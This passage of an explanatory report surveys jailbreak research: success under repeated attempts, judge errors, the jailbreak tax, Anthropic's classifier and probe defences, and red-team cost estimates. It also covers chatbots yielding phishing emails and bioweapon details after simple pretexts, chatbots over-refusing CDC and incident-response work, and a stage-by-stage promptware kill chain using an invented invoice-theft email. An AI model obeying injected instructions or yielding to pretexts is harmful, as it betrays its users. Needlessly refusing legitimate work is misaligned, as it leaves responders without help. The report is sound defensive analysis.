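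Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, built a model of these differences. Each request has a basic barrier α, and each random variation of it adds another barrier η. The probability that an answer is harmful is:

p = e^(−α − η/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Some requests therefore stay hard however often someone tries them, and some variations are much more likely to succeed than others. Biroli fitted the model to five small downloadable models using up to 100 variations per request, then used it to predict results for 10,000. Hughes and colleagues had found that success followed a simple curve called a power law, which let them forecast from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Biroli found that the curve's exponent changes as attempts accumulate, so longer forecasts would be riskier.

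Defences also make repeated attempts depend on each other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested two defences for Gemma‑2‑9B by trying each of 100 requests 100 times. One defence, which told the model to assess the request as part of its answer, stopped 99.8% of single attempts. The other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. The self-assessing model failed at least once on 12 requests, and the classifier on 10. If the attempts had been independent and the requests equally hard, they would have failed on about 18 and 99 requests respectively.

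This is probably because a fixed classifier always gives the same result for the same prompt, so it fails on the same few requests. A model that assesses the request afresh each time may give a different result on the next attempt. A defence that blocks more single attempts can therefore be no safer against someone who keeps trying.

Repeated attempts are not always independent. The same researchers found that an early version of their experiment used the same prompt and model settings every time, so 100 tries amounted to one try repeated. They reran everything with more randomness in the model's answers. In attacks that learn from refusals, the attempts do vary, but each depends on the ones before it.

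A jailbreak that works once may not work again. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted prompts that had worked, only about 20% of the answers were harmful. This is a problem for anyone hoping to sell a dependable jailbreak, but not for someone who needs only one document.

### Poor requests and unreliable judges

A jailbreak's success rate means little if the test requests don't warrant refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly prohibited requests. Models had answered some of them without any jailbreak, and several asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that, of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, another common set, asked for bomb-making instructions, so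 the set counted one topic many times. Other sets contained questions that no model could answer.

Judges introduce larger errors. The simplest kind searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with a trained classifier and with a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The table shows the share of the 150 request-model combinations that each judge counted as successful.

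| Technique | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Repeated revision by another model | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Fiction | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| List of examples | 14% | 1% | 15% |
| No jailbreak | 13% | 1% | 8% |

Translation ranks first according to two judges and last according to the third. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final answers to translated requests only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. The techniques were also allowed different numbers of attempts, so the rows are not a fair ranking. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of attempts allowed for the story and for another rewriting method on Vicuna, the story went from 32 percentage points behind the other method to 50 ahead.

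Nobody independently checked which of the three judges was right. Souly and colleagues did test other judges, using 1,361 answers that people had rated for harmfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases overestimated harm by an average of 0.48. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, overestimated harm by an average of 0.01, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one.

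Even a fairly accurate judge can create a difference where none exists. If α is now the true success rate, the rate a test will report on average is:

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true jailbreak success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge recognises 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the reported success rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the second model, its reported rate is 46%, so it looks much safer.

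Repeated attempts increase false alarms as well as real successes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it would report success on 63% of requests after 100 independent attempts at each, even if every answer was harmless. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged answer by hand. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged 100 times, and the three judges gave success rates of 100%, 80% and 50%. One researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%.

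### Whether the answers are any good

StrongREJECT gives credit only for answers that might help. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer is rated on how specific and how convincing it is, and its score is the average of those two ratings, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. On this measure, most jailbreaks did much worse than their inventors had reported.

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks made models less capable as well as less likely to refuse. They tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, which had no safety training and so no refusals to overcome, and on GPT‑4o with 171 harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

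Nikolić and colleagues named this loss the jailbreak tax. They needed questions that a model would refuse but that had known answers, so they trained or instructed Llama models to refuse mathematics and biology. They then compared each jailbroken model's accuracy with the original's:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Only questions that the jailbroken model answered counted towards its accuracy. The jailbreak tax, meaning the share of accuracy lost, reached 92% in the worst case. When another model repeatedly revised the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B lost about 91% of its accuracy on school mathematics, which implies a fall from 94% to roughly 8%. Long lists of examples reduced its accuracy very little. To trigger Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards, the researchers reworded mathematics problems to mention things such as bombs, and the jailbreaks reduced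 its accuracy by up to 26%. Jailbreaks that succeeded equally often could have very different taxes, and the tax was no lower for larger Llama models.

In a 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. The jailbreaks reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy by an average of 33.1%, but reduced Opus 4.6's by only 7.7% when it could reason at length. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 was more accurate on every set than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%.

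The choice of jailbreaks may explain some of the disagreement. In Nikolić and colleagues' tests, the method that caused the largest losses had another model rewrite the prompt, which could garble the problem. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, from which a capable model can recover the original question. They also asked for each answer in ten ways and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

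Jailbreaks still reduce performance more on harder tasks. Across the Claude models, losses averaged 22% on the question set that needed the most reasoning and 12% on the one that needed the least. A preliminary test used a version of Opus 4.6, trained not to refuse, as an agent, and some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. Multiple-choice scores may therefore underestimate how much a jailbreak reduces an agent's performance in a long attack.

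A successful jailbreak may not give usable help, even when the tax is low. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues found that a combined attack got harmful answers to 67 of 100 requests on Llama‑3.1‑8B, but only 24 of the requests produced details specific enough to act on. For Gemma‑2‑9B, the numbers were 15 and 1.

### From laboratory requests to criminal use

Researchers choose requests that models should clearly refuse, and usually state the harmful aim outright. A criminal has no reason to state it, and can ask for an ordinary delivery message to use in a fraud. None of these success rates counts such requests.

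A successful answer may also add nothing to what a criminal could already find. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could give a good answer to within an hour, so that publishing the answers would do no harm. This makes StrongREJECT a good test of whether a model complies but a poor test of uplift, which is how much more someone can do with the model than without it. Measuring uplift would require comparing people doing the same task with and without the jailbroken model.

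Many experiments also leave out some of a commercial product's safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues and Biroli ran downloadable models, where no company monitors the user's account. Hughes and colleagues turned off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. A customer who sent 10,000 versions of a prohibited request to a commercial chatbot would risk being banned long before finishing, which is one reason to test complete products.

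A success rate also cannot be converted into a number of crimes. It does not show how many criminals try to jailbreak chatbots or which techniques they prefer, and criminals' own records are better evidence on both. It is also calculated as if each request were a separate goal, whereas a crime may need many answers in a row. If a job takes 100 steps and a jailbreak works 99% of the time at each, all 100 steps succeed without a refusal only about 37% of the time. A criminal who can retry failed steps will do better, as long as the account stays open and they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

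## Tests of live chatbots by red teams, bounty hunters and outside auditors

An attacker testing a finished chatbot faces all its safeguards at once, including classifiers that many laboratory experiments leave out. Companies use red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, and offer bounties to outsiders who find them. Governments, security companies and journalists also run tests.

### Anthropic's classifier trials

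*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's original design. The company starts with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and permitted kinds of content, and uses it to generate synthetic training examples for two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model generates it.

In an early trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get Claude to answer ten prohibited questions. Nobody got answers to more than five, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*. Anthropic also tried 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a language model. Its classifiers cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. That still left about 440 working prompts, so an attacker with a large and varied supply would probably have found one.

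These classifiers refused 0.38% of real requests and added 23% to computing costs, which made them hard to use widely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reports two kinds of attack that got past them. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer, for instance with code words. One classifier checked answers without the prompt, so it could miss disguised ones. Such attacks also made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another.

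Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the prompt. It used more compute, so they added a less compute-intensive classifier that screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious part, about 10%, to the exchange classifier.

In the newest version, a probe does the screening. The probe is a simple formula that multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results. It costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed the activations in order to write its answer. Training averages the score over 16 tokens so that one suspicious word does not block an innocent answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their scores:

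final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic tested each version by offering bounties for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded the answers against a list of criteria. An answer counted as harmful if its score was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards, and a jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

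| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Computing cost, compared with the older design | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Four of the jailbreaks against the oldest version worked on all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours' work each. One jailbreak worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and took 100 hours. In the bounty program, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight against either of the last two versions. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest version.

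The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in security. If the newest version had been no stronger than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they were not, so the real uncertainty is greater. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between some trials. The definition of high-risk excludes a jailbreak that gets full answers to five questions, although an attacker might need only one answer.

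According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also checks conversations in two stages. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more computation examines those that do. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm instead, so it is less likely to send an ordinary biology lesson to the second stage.

### How long government experts need

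The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, measures safeguards by how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, compared two models released six months apart. He said the older one took about ten minutes and the newer one more than seven hours. The team had broken every model it had tried.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls it a 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which suggests a broad trend, but the figure compares only two models. An attack that was already public worked on the older model, so part of the increase reflects the time it takes to invent an attack rather than look one up.

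*Inside the British Lab Hunting for Dangers Lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that Davies' team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The difference from the earlier seven-hour result doesn't show that safeguards had weakened, because the two figures may concern different subjects and the team's methods had improved in the meantime. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that Zhu and colleagues later ran against Anthropic's biology classifier. Hours of expert work become a less useful measure once software does the searching.

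The institute also ran a public contest with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked models in various situations. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymised models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, figures that appear to come from this contest. About one attempt in 29 succeeded, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

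More capable models were slightly harder to break, but their scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits most of the recent progress to companies' spending on safeguards, such as separate classifiers and extra training. If that is right, developers cannot expect the problem to disappear as their models become more capable.

### Comparing products from different companies

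*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyber attacks. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts, wrote software that recombined the parts into new attacks, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the four models. The estimates assume that the attacker uses the same software.

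FAR.AI found a jailbreak that worked in every domain for $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and for less than $300 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak for cyber attacks alone cost $24 on Grok. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000. Some parts of the attacks that worked on the weaker models came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI says anyone could find them in about fifteen minutes.

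The dollar figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. An experienced attacker could learn from partial successes, which increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks from the test. It had previously tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic may have fixed weaknesses that FAR.AI knew about. That would make Claude look stronger against FAR.AI's methods than against other attackers' methods, but a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large for this to explain.

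A criminal who fails to jailbreak Claude can try Grok, so stronger safeguards at one company may move misuse to another without reducing the total.

The networking and security company Cisco tested a larger group, 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI (Conley and Chang, 2026, *Proprietary Problems*). It tried 2,006 single prompts on each model, and then conversations in which the attacker could adapt after a refusal. The table gives the attacks' success rates against six of the models.

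| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| GPT‑5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

GPT‑5.4 resisted single-prompt attacks far better than Nova 2 Lite, but the ranking reversed for attacks spread over a conversation. Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish single-prompt and conversation results, along with results for each conversational strategy. Averaged across models, role-play was the most successful strategy, at 30%, and gradual escalation the least, at 20%. On every strategy, the gap between the most and least resistant models was at least 79 percentage points.

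The percentages partly reflect Cisco's choice of prompts, since it deliberately included some that had worked well before. Cisco counted an attack as successful if its existing evaluation process had recorded that the attacker achieved the objective, and Conley and Chang did not recheck those judgments. The prohibited content ranged from murder to profanity, and hate speech had the highest success rate of any content type in the single-prompt test. The researchers tested the models through APIs, without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add.

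In July 2026 The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Amy Chang, who heads the research, said no model could be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

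The article's headline also gives success rates of up to 88%, and its text gives a range of 8% to 88% across 15 models. Those numbers match the May report's results across all kinds of prohibited content, so they are not success rates for biological weapons. The May report couldn't provide reliable biological-weapons rates for individual models, because most categories had only five attempts per model, and one more success would raise a model's rate by 20 percentage points.

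Getting information about biological weapons is also a much easier test than Anthropic's, which requires detailed answers to most of a set of questions. Some facts about pathogens are in textbooks. Cisco's five-turn result is good evidence that patient questioning can get a chatbot to discuss topics its maker meant to block. How much this helps a would-be attacker depends on what the chatbot discloses.

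### Journalists, scientists and a phishing trial

Scientists have judged some of those disclosures themselves. In *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Dance described conversations that researchers had shared with The New York Times. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provided conversations in which ChatGPT explained how to spread biological agents over a city, Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock industries, and Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), which carried the same investigation, reported more than a dozen conversations and noted that most experts still consider a major biological catastrophe unlikely.

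People looking for failures chose these examples, so the examples cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots fail. Expert review has an advantage over automated scoring because an expert can tell a workable method from a plausible mistake. But an expert may ask better questions than a novice would, and may fill gaps in the answer without noticing.

*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes the Wall Street Journal investigation, which looked at ordinary users. Since the summer of 2025, hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make bioweapons or poisons, mostly poisons. Specialists who later reviewed the conversations considered some of the answers dangerously accurate, and some were simple enough for a high-school student. OpenAI banned the users. It told the newspaper that its models are designed to refuse harmful requests and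 that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. The bans support the claim that it can identify such attempts and disrupt them, but OpenAI imposed them after the chatbot had answered.

Almost all these tests stop when the chatbot replies. For the investigation *We set out to craft the perfect phishing scam* (2025), Reuters and Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard University, also tested chatbot-written emails on people. They asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI) to write phishing emails aimed at older people. When a chatbot objected, a simple pretext, such as saying the email was for research or a novel, often changed its reply. Reuters and Heiding then sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, about 11% of whom clicked on a link.

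That is about 12 people, which is too few to rank the chatbots. A click is also much less serious than a stolen password or a payment, and the figure does not show whether emails written by a person would have done worse. The trial does add evidence of a complete path from a request that the companies prohibit to a real person's mistake. Nobody needed a cipher, thousands of attempts or expert knowledge, and the emails were usable without changes. Usable output is easier to get for phishing than for nerve agents, because a convincing email does not have to be technically correct.

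### What happens to a reported jailbreak

The AI Security Institute reports its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Davies said his team had worked this way on ChatGPT Agent, GPT‑5 and Anthropic's classifiers. The arrangement is voluntary and suits a government team with direct contacts at the companies. Independent researchers have to use bounty programs, a company's reporting address or an intermediary.

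One intermediary is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long handled reports of software flaws. The center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a jailbreak called Inception, which puts one fictional scenario inside another. Almost the same wording worked on eight companies' products. The center notified most of the companies on 6 March 2025 and published its notice, without the prompts, on 25 April.

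The notice included a reply only from DeepSeek, which called Inception a traditional jailbreak and denied that it was a flaw in the system's architecture. The center recorded that it had received no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. But according to the same notice, various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, so a missing statement does not prove that a company did nothing.

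Inception was mentioned again on 5 December 2026 in a complaint about Anthropic. The Greek technology site iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that a security researcher and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock-market flotation, the researcher tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher said Anthropic did not answer further messages.

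This is one person's account, and a single successful retest does not show how reliably the jailbreak works. Anthropic could argue that the matter is minor, since the CERT Coordination Center rated the jailbreaks, taken alone, as low severity, and they might well score 0 on Anthropic's draft severity scale. That would justify giving the report the lowest priority but not calling it resolved, because exact prompts that a company has already received are the easiest kind to test again.

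Anthropic responded very differently to the White House's report that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June. It gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and asked for an assessment. Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her. Willison (2026) quoted an assessment that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, of the kind security teams make when they find, fix and test flaws. On this view, Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

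Software companies can usually confirm a reported flaw by checking whether a program does something its designers never intended. With a chatbot, the company and the person reporting may disagree about whether the answer was wrong. This is fairly easy to settle when someone has used a fictional story to get a drug recipe, but much harder when the chatbot has found bugs in code, since a paying customer may have wanted the same answer.

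### When strict safeguards block the wrong people

Chatbots that refuse too much can hinder customers doing legitimate work. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during an outbreak of hantavirus, a disease people usually catch from rodents. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a break-in, and its main cloud-based language model refused to analyse the forensic evidence. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, says the refusal delayed Hugging Face's response.

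Investigators have to look at stolen passwords, malicious code and the commands an intruder used, so their requests can closely resemble an attacker's, and chatbots may refuse them. Cisco Talos calls the resulting delay a "safety penalty" and argues that it favours attackers, who can use models without restrictions. It advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse, and to consider sending refused requests to an unrestricted model on their own computers. Cisco sells security products, and one incident cannot show how often such delays happen. The advice is still sensible, because teams should find out what a chatbot will refuse before a break-in happens.

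Average refusal rates understate this problem for the people affected. Anthropic's newest classifier refused 0.05% of real requests, or one in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. But the refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly. If one request in 1,000 concerned dangerous pathogens and all the refusals fell on those requests, the classifier would refuse half of them. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of concentration. Their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did, even though all of them refused the same share of general conversation.

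Companies therefore have reasons to loosen safeguards as well as to tighten them. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI's executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, to avoid obstructing health researchers. Meanwhile, employees were finding troubling answers in other users' conversations. Access programs for vetted professionals could ease the conflict, but a hospital or a small company may not think to apply until an emergency has begun.

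### Why tests of one product disagree

Much of the disagreement between test results arises because a model's safeguards are stronger for some subjects than for others. Davies' team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. The developer had invested heavily in the biological safeguards. A company's impressive results for a new model and users' screenshots of it complying with harmful requests can therefore both be accurate.

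Results also depend on the testers' skill. In Anthropic's bounty program, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions past the two-stage classifier in 569,000 attempts. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty attracts people who think the payment is worth their time, so an unclaimed bounty may mean only that the best attackers didn't take part.

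Two people may also be testing different systems under the same name. When Conley and Chang switched on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning, the success rate in conversations fell from 88% to 43% in otherwise identical tests. Customers who use the model through another company's application may not know whether reasoning is on.

Safeguards can be missing on some routes to a model without the developer noticing. *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (Loupia, 2026) describes a risk report that Anthropic published in August. For eleven months, the filters meant to block conversations about biological weapons were switched off on platforms that Anthropic's contractors used. Even a long test of the public chatbot would not have detected this.

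Testers give fraud less attention than weapons. The long expert hours, the bounties and the most expensive classifiers mostly concern biological and chemical weapons. The ten-minute figure is probably a better guide than the five-hour one to how long it takes to get a phishing email, and in the Reuters trial a short excuse was often enough.

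## Promptware: what the term covers and its seven stages

Promptware attacks became possible when companies connected language models to email accounts, calendars and databases, and let the models' output control what the software did next. An attacker could then make an application forward private messages or change a price.

### How the term developed

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi introduced the term, spelled "PromptWare", in *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm* (2024). They argued that jailbreaking a chatbot for oneself was not a significant security threat, because harmful information was already on the web and nobody gained anything by making a chatbot insult them. They were more worried about applications in which a model plans a series of tasks and the software carries them out.

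They defined PromptWare as an input that combines a jailbreak with commands that make the model return whatever output will trigger the malicious activity. One of their targets was an email assistant that planned four tasks for each message: find a free date, draft a reply, check that the reply was safe and send it. An attacker who knew this sequence could write an email that sent the assistant into an endless loop, running up the bill for calls to the model.

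A more advanced version did not require the attacker to know about the application. The input told the model to identify the kind of application it was in, find valuable assets, list malicious things it could do with them, choose one and do it. The attacker would not know the outcome in advance. Cohen and colleagues used this method to make a shopping chatbot alter database tables, which could have given a customer an unauthorised discount. They had built the applications themselves, so the experiments showed that such attacks were feasible but did not show that any product on the market was vulnerable.

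In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked a real product, Google's Gemini assistants, and defined promptware more loosely, as any input that manipulates a model while it is in use. This definition no longer required a jailbreak. It covered both direct injection, as when a customer talks a shop's chatbot into a discount, and indirect injection, for instance through a calendar invitation.

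In January 2026 Brodt and colleagues organised these attacks into a kill chain, a model of an attack as a sequence of stages. They adapted it from one that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 for conventional cyberattacks. Their chain had five stages: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, lateral movement and actions on objective. A second version in February had seven. It added reconnaissance and made command and control a separate stage instead of a form of persistence.

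In the February version, Brodt and colleagues define promptware as a "malware execution mechanism triggered through prompts engineered to exploit an application's LLM" (large language model). This excludes ordinary software exploits and tampering with a model during training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats promptware and such tampering as complementary, since someone could train a hidden behaviour into a model and later use promptware to trigger it. The January definition also required intent, so a web page that confused an assistant by accident would not count.

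### One invented attack, stage by stage

Suppose Mara keeps the accounts for a furniture importer. Her AI assistant can search her email, save notes about her preferences, open web pages and send messages. An attacker wants the company's invoices to help write convincing messages asking its customers to pay into a different bank account.

The attacker gains **initial access** with an email that looks like a supplier's delivery schedule but also contains instructions for the assistant. The email has no effect until a few days later, when Mara asks which deliveries are due. The assistant then retrieves it, and the instructions enter the model's input along with her question. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, points out that such an email has to look unremarkable to a person and be relevant enough for the software to retrieve.

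Mara's assistant normally refuses to send financial records to strangers. In the **privilege escalation** stage, an attacker overcomes that refusal, perhaps by falsely claiming that the auditors have asked for the records. The equivalent in a conventional break-in is moving from an ordinary user's account to an administrator's. Brodt and colleagues place jailbreaking in this stage, along with ways around restrictions in the surrounding software. For example, some developers limit the actions an assistant can start in the same step as it reads untrusted text, and attackers have responded with instructions that take effect at a later step.

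During **reconnaissance**, the assistant follows the instructions to find out what it can access. It finds a folder of invoices and the company's address book. Attackers who use conventional malware usually do this research before they break in. In a promptware attack, the victim's own model does it afterwards, so the attacker can send the same email to many companies without knowing how each has set up its assistant.

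**Persistence** lets the attack continue after the conversation ends. The original email provides a weak form, which Brodt and colleagues call retrieval-dependent. The email stays in Mara's mailbox and can take effect again whenever the assistant retrieves it, but retrieval becomes less likely as newer messages arrive. Retrieval-independent persistence is stronger. If the assistant saves the instructions as a note about Mara's preferences, they will load in every later conversation, whatever she asks.

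The saved note can also include an order to check a web page for new instructions, which gives the attacker **command and control**. After getting the invoices, the attacker can edit the page to request the customer list, without sending Mara anything else. Brodt and colleagues count this stage only when the model itself fetches the instructions. This excludes attacks in which some attackers use an assistant to install conventional malware that then contacts the attacker.

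**Lateral movement** spreads the attack beyond Mara's assistant. The assistant might copy the instructions into messages to her colleagues, whose assistants then read them, or use its permissions to open another application on her computer. The instructions can also spread through a normal business process, such as when the company's software automatically copies customers' emails into a task list that a programmer's assistant later summarises.

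The last stage is **actions on objective**, in which the assistant sends the invoices to the attacker. The possible damage depends on the assistant's tools, its permissions and how much it can do without approval. If Mara had to approve every message to a new address, she could stop the theft, though she might approve the message without reading it.

An attacker who wanted only the latest invoice might need just initial access and the final action. None of the 36 incidents that Brodt and colleagues surveyed included all seven stages. They say attackers may skip or combine stages, and describe the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". They also state that jailbreaking is sometimes unnecessary and that command and control is optional. The other entries in the last column below follow from how each stage works.

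| Stage | What the attacker needs | Can the attacker skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A way to get a prompt into the model's input | No |
| Privilege escalation | A way past a refusal or restriction | Yes, if the application would do the task anyway |
| Reconnaissance | A model that can identify its own tools and data | Yes, if the attacker already knows the application |
| Persistence | Stored text that the application will read again | Yes, if one interaction is enough |
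| Command and control | Instructions that stay active, and a model that can fetch content from the internet | Yes, if the goal will not change |
| Lateral movement | Connections to other people, applications or devices | Yes, if the first application can reach the target |
| Actions on objective | Tools and permissions that can cause the intended harm | No, if the attack is to achieve anything |

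### Comparison with SQL, script and command injection

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that use the SQL query language. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. In script injection, an attacker gets code into a web page, and the code runs in other visitors' browsers. In command injection, the attacker's text reaches the operating system as a command. McHugh's company, Preamble, reported the weakness in language models to OpenAI in May 2022 and originally called it command injection.

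Brodt and colleagues compare promptware with all three. Each attack works because a program mixes an outsider's text with its own instructions. Script injection had already led to malware, and they cite Samy, a 2005 worm that spread through profiles on the social network MySpace.

One difference is that a model may follow an instruction in one conversation and ignore it in the next, whereas an injected database command does the same thing every time if the database and its settings stay the same.

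SQL injection also has a reliable remedy. Programmers can send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. A language model receives everything as one stream, and no equivalent remedy exists. According to McHugh, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the comparison dangerous because it may lead defenders to expect a similar remedy.

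NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends treating prompt injection as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker manipulates into using authority the attacker lacks. Mara's assistant fits this description well, because it is allowed to open her invoices and the attacker is not.

### AI-enabled malware and other uses of the word

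SC Media's *Promptware kill chain* introduces promptware as a category of "AI-enabled attacks". The phrase is confusing because it suits AI-enabled malware even better.

Google described one example, PROMPTFLUX, in November 2025. The script uses Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. HONESTCUE, which Google described in February 2026, obtains source code for its next stage from Gemini, then compiles and runs it in memory. PROMPTSPY, an Android program that the security company ESET reported the same month, sends Gemini information about what is on the phone's screen. It uses the replies to keep itself pinned in the list of recent apps, which makes it harder to close.

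In all three, the attacker has to get a program running on the victim's device, and the program uses the model as an outside service. With promptware, the victim's own application carries out the attacker's instructions. This difference affects who can intervene. Google can close an account that malware uses to reach Gemini, but promptware usually works through the victim's account, a legitimate customer's account.

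An attack can include both conventional malware and promptware. McHugh describes malware, reported by the security company Check Point, that contained text intended to make an AI security tool declare the file harmless. That text fits the definition of promptware. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026) has since adapted another malware term, adware, to describe hidden instructions that influence how an AI agent behaves.

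Some software engineers use "promptware" to mean software made of prompts, without implying anything malicious. They use "promptware engineering" for the methods of writing, testing and maintaining those prompts.

### Whether "malware" is the right word

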